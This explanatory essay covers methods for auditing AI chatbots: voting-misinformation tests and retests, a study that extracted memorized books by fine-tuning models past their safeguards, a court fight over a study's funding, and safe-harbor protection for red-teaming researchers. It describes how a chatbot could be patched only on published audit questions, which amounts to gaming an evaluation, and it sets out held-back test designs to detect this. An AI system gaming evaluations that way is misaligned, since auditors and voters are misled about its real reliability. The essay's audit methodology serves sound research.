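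Another study, from March 2026, suggests that safeguards can hide memorized text without removing it. According to IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies*, the researchers further trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and then recovered up to 90% of some copyrighted books. Other researchers can keep repeating the DeepSeek experiment because that model's weights are public. They can repeat the GPT-4o and Gemini experiments only while the companies offer those versions for further training.

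### Audits of voting information

When chatbots give false information about voting, researchers have much less time to notify companies privately, because the election may be over within 90 days. On 2 November, the day before the US midterm elections, NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

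Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The objection is reasonable, since a chatbot can behave very differently on its website. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web, which largely answers the objection if it asked the same questions there.

Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. That doesn't contradict the October figure, and only a retest could show how much Copilot improved. If the error rate had fallen from 25% to 10%, each round of testing would need about 100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The tester should also retest the other six chatbots, in case they all improved when election offices updated their websites.

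Some questions can't be reused in a retest because their answers change. After an election, "What is the last day to register?" has a different answer, and a chatbot that got October's deadline wrong might get the next one right by luck. Questions about lasting rules, such as which documents a voter must bring, are better.

An earlier audit did include a retest. In 2023 two European nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot, about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates. The groups told Microsoft, which said it would address the problems. They took another sample about a month later and found little had changed.

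Without the retest, readers would have had only Microsoft's promise. A month may have been too short to retrain the model, but Microsoft could have edited the system prompt or blocked election questions within days. The two audits don't show whether Copilot improved between 2023 and 2026, because they used different questions about different countries.

### Telling a broad fix from a narrow one

After reading a published audit, a company can fix its chatbot's answers to the audit's questions and leave the rest unchanged. The chatbot then does very well when tested again on the same questions, but voters who ask other questions still get wrong answers. The company may not be trying to cheat, because engineers naturally start with the examples they have.

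The best protection is to keep some questions unpublished. Suppose researchers write 80 voting questions and split them at random into two sets of 40. They test and publish one set, and the chatbot gets 12 wrong. Because the split was random, it would probably have got about as many wrong in the set they held back. After the company announces a fix, the researchers run both sets. The chatbot now gets 2 of the published questions wrong and 11 of the unpublished ones. If the fix had helped equally with both sets, chance would produce a gap this large in that direction less than 1% of the time. The company therefore very probably fixed the published questions and little else. If the chatbot had got only 3 of the unpublished questions wrong, a broad improvement would be the better explanation.

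The researchers must not send the unpublished questions to the chatbot before the retest, because the company logs every prompt. For the same reason, each further retest needs new questions.

Rewording the questions catches a different kind of narrow fix. A chatbot might answer "Can I register on election day in Wisconsin?" correctly but fail someone who writes, "I just moved to Madison and never registered. Is it too late to vote on Tuesday?" The second version is closer to how people ask for help, and it requires the chatbot to work out which rule applies.

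Testers should also ask each question several times. A chatbot that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will usually pass a single try but has only a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) shows that even very capable models are less reliable than a single try suggests. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. On average, each model couldn't reliably answer about 76 questions, compared with about 16 wrong answers on a single try. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how poorly it can perform.

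A model can fail the stricter standard on a question by answering wrongly just once in many attempts, so the 86% doesn't mean that users would get wrong answers 14% of the time. But even an occasional false accusation or wrong polling date can do harm, so the stricter standard suits a test of whether a company has fixed such an error.

Kelly and colleagues also found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. A company could therefore improve a chatbot's answers to typed questions by letting it reason longer, yet barely change how it reads a photographed ballot. This might not show in an overall score, so testers should report results for text and images separately.

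Asking 40 questions in five wordings, ten times per wording, produces 2,000 answers from one chatbot and 14,000 from seven. Software can do much of the grading if people check a sample, but a small nonprofit may still have to choose between testing more chatbots and testing each one thoroughly.

### The study that authors stopped citing

When nobody can repeat a test, readers have to rely more on the people who ran it, so it matters who paid them. In autumn 2026, a dispute arose over a study's funding in the book authors' lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The dispute shows how a court can drop research from a case without deciding whether it is sound, although no patch could have affected this study because it didn't test a chatbot's answers.

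*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched the books to daily sales on Amazon. Books with more than 25% of their text flagged as AI-written made up 20% of the sample and 12.1% of sales. The number of sampled books selling in a calendar quarter grew 19.2-fold over three years, while revenue grew 8.9-fold.

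The gap between those two growth rates is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so the number on sale was bound to grow, and older books usually sell less. A better comparison covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. In seven of eight genres, average revenue over that period for books with no detected AI text was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is observational, so something other than AI could have caused part of the fall.

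The paper was useful to the writers suing OpenAI because fair use depends partly on harm to the market. In the suit against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria had said that a flood of competing AI-written works could decide such a case, but that evidence of such a flood was missing. Tuhin Chakrabarty, the paper's lead author, was an expert witness for the writers suing OpenAI.

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to bar those authors from relying on the paper and to strike a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski. The companies said the authors' lawyers had funded the paper, which the authors and the researchers denied in sworn declarations. On 2 October the authors told the court they would no longer rely on the paper, and four days later Stein granted the motion "without opposition". His one-paragraph order does not address the funding, according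 to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

OpenAI presents the matter differently in its timeline of the litigation, stating as fact that the lawyers failed to disclose that they had funded the study. It then says that the court granted the motion "and plaintiffs withdrew the study", which could suggest that the ruling came first. But the plaintiffs had withdrawn their reliance on the paper before Stein ruled, which is different from the researchers retracting it.

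Nobody has publicly explained why the authors gave way. They may have expected to lose, or decided that a fight over funding would distract from stronger evidence. The order does not settle who paid for the study or whether its results are right.

Other researchers would struggle to check those results, whoever funded the work. The sales figures came from a private database that one of the five largest publishers maintains, and publishers have an interest in how courts decide these cases. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the March study that recovered books from models after further training. A skeptic can repeat the DeepSeek part of that study but would need the publisher's permission to redo the sales analysis.

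Once a company patches a chatbot, outsiders can't check an earlier study of it by collecting the data again. Funding can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they report, though it doesn't make a result false. Publishing the test plan in advance and releasing every answer would reduce that influence, and disclosing the funding lets readers judge whatever influence remains.

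### Fixing the harm and keeping the evidence

Many researchers would be glad if a company fixed the errors they reported. They test a chatbot on voting rules to get voters better answers, and a company would be acting badly if it left false answers in place so that others could reproduce the study. On this view, a finding that no longer holds because the company acted on it is a success.

A patch changes the public chatbot, but it doesn't require anyone to destroy the old version or its records. If those are lost, the company can dismiss a published study as outdated, and later researchers can't learn why the failure happened or how broadly the fix applied. They also can't tell whether a new model has the same fault or a different one that looks similar.

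How long researchers should wait before publishing depends on the harm a chatbot's answers could do. Ninety days is reasonable when it reproduces memorized novels, because the delay harms few readers. If it gives a wrong registration deadline, researchers should probably tell the company and the public at once. They can record the answers before giving notice and set aside unused questions for the retest.

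Companies could also keep a dated archive of each version, including its weights, system prompt and filters. But an archive would preserve the harmful material too. The Munich court that ruled for the German songwriters treated memorized lyrics inside a model as unlawful copies, so a rights holder might demand that a company delete the version a researcher wants to study. A court or regulator could let the company keep a sealed copy for research and evidence but not for public use.

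Outsiders benefit from archives only if they can use them. A company could let approved researchers send prompts to old versions without sharing the weights. If the company alone chose the researchers, it could turn away its critics, so an independent body should choose them. Researchers would also need the right to publish results without the company's approval. Old versions with dangerous abilities would need tighter limits on access than those that only got voting dates wrong.

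A public change log would be cheaper. Each entry could give the date, the product, the kind of change (such as a filter or new training) and whether it followed an outside report. Such a log would have helped readers judge Microsoft's statement about Copilot. It shouldn't name private people who complained, or describe a filter so precisely that users could easily avoid it. A company's lawyers may worry that an entry will look like an admission, though Rule 407 would reduce that risk in federal court.

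Researchers also need protection from the companies they test. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a company could suspend or sue a researcher who runs a study like that of Ahmed and colleagues. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

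The worry about lawsuits is realistic. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The same group later estimated how many sexualized images Grok had made. A large university might be able to afford to defend such a suit, but a small nonprofit could decide not to run the test.
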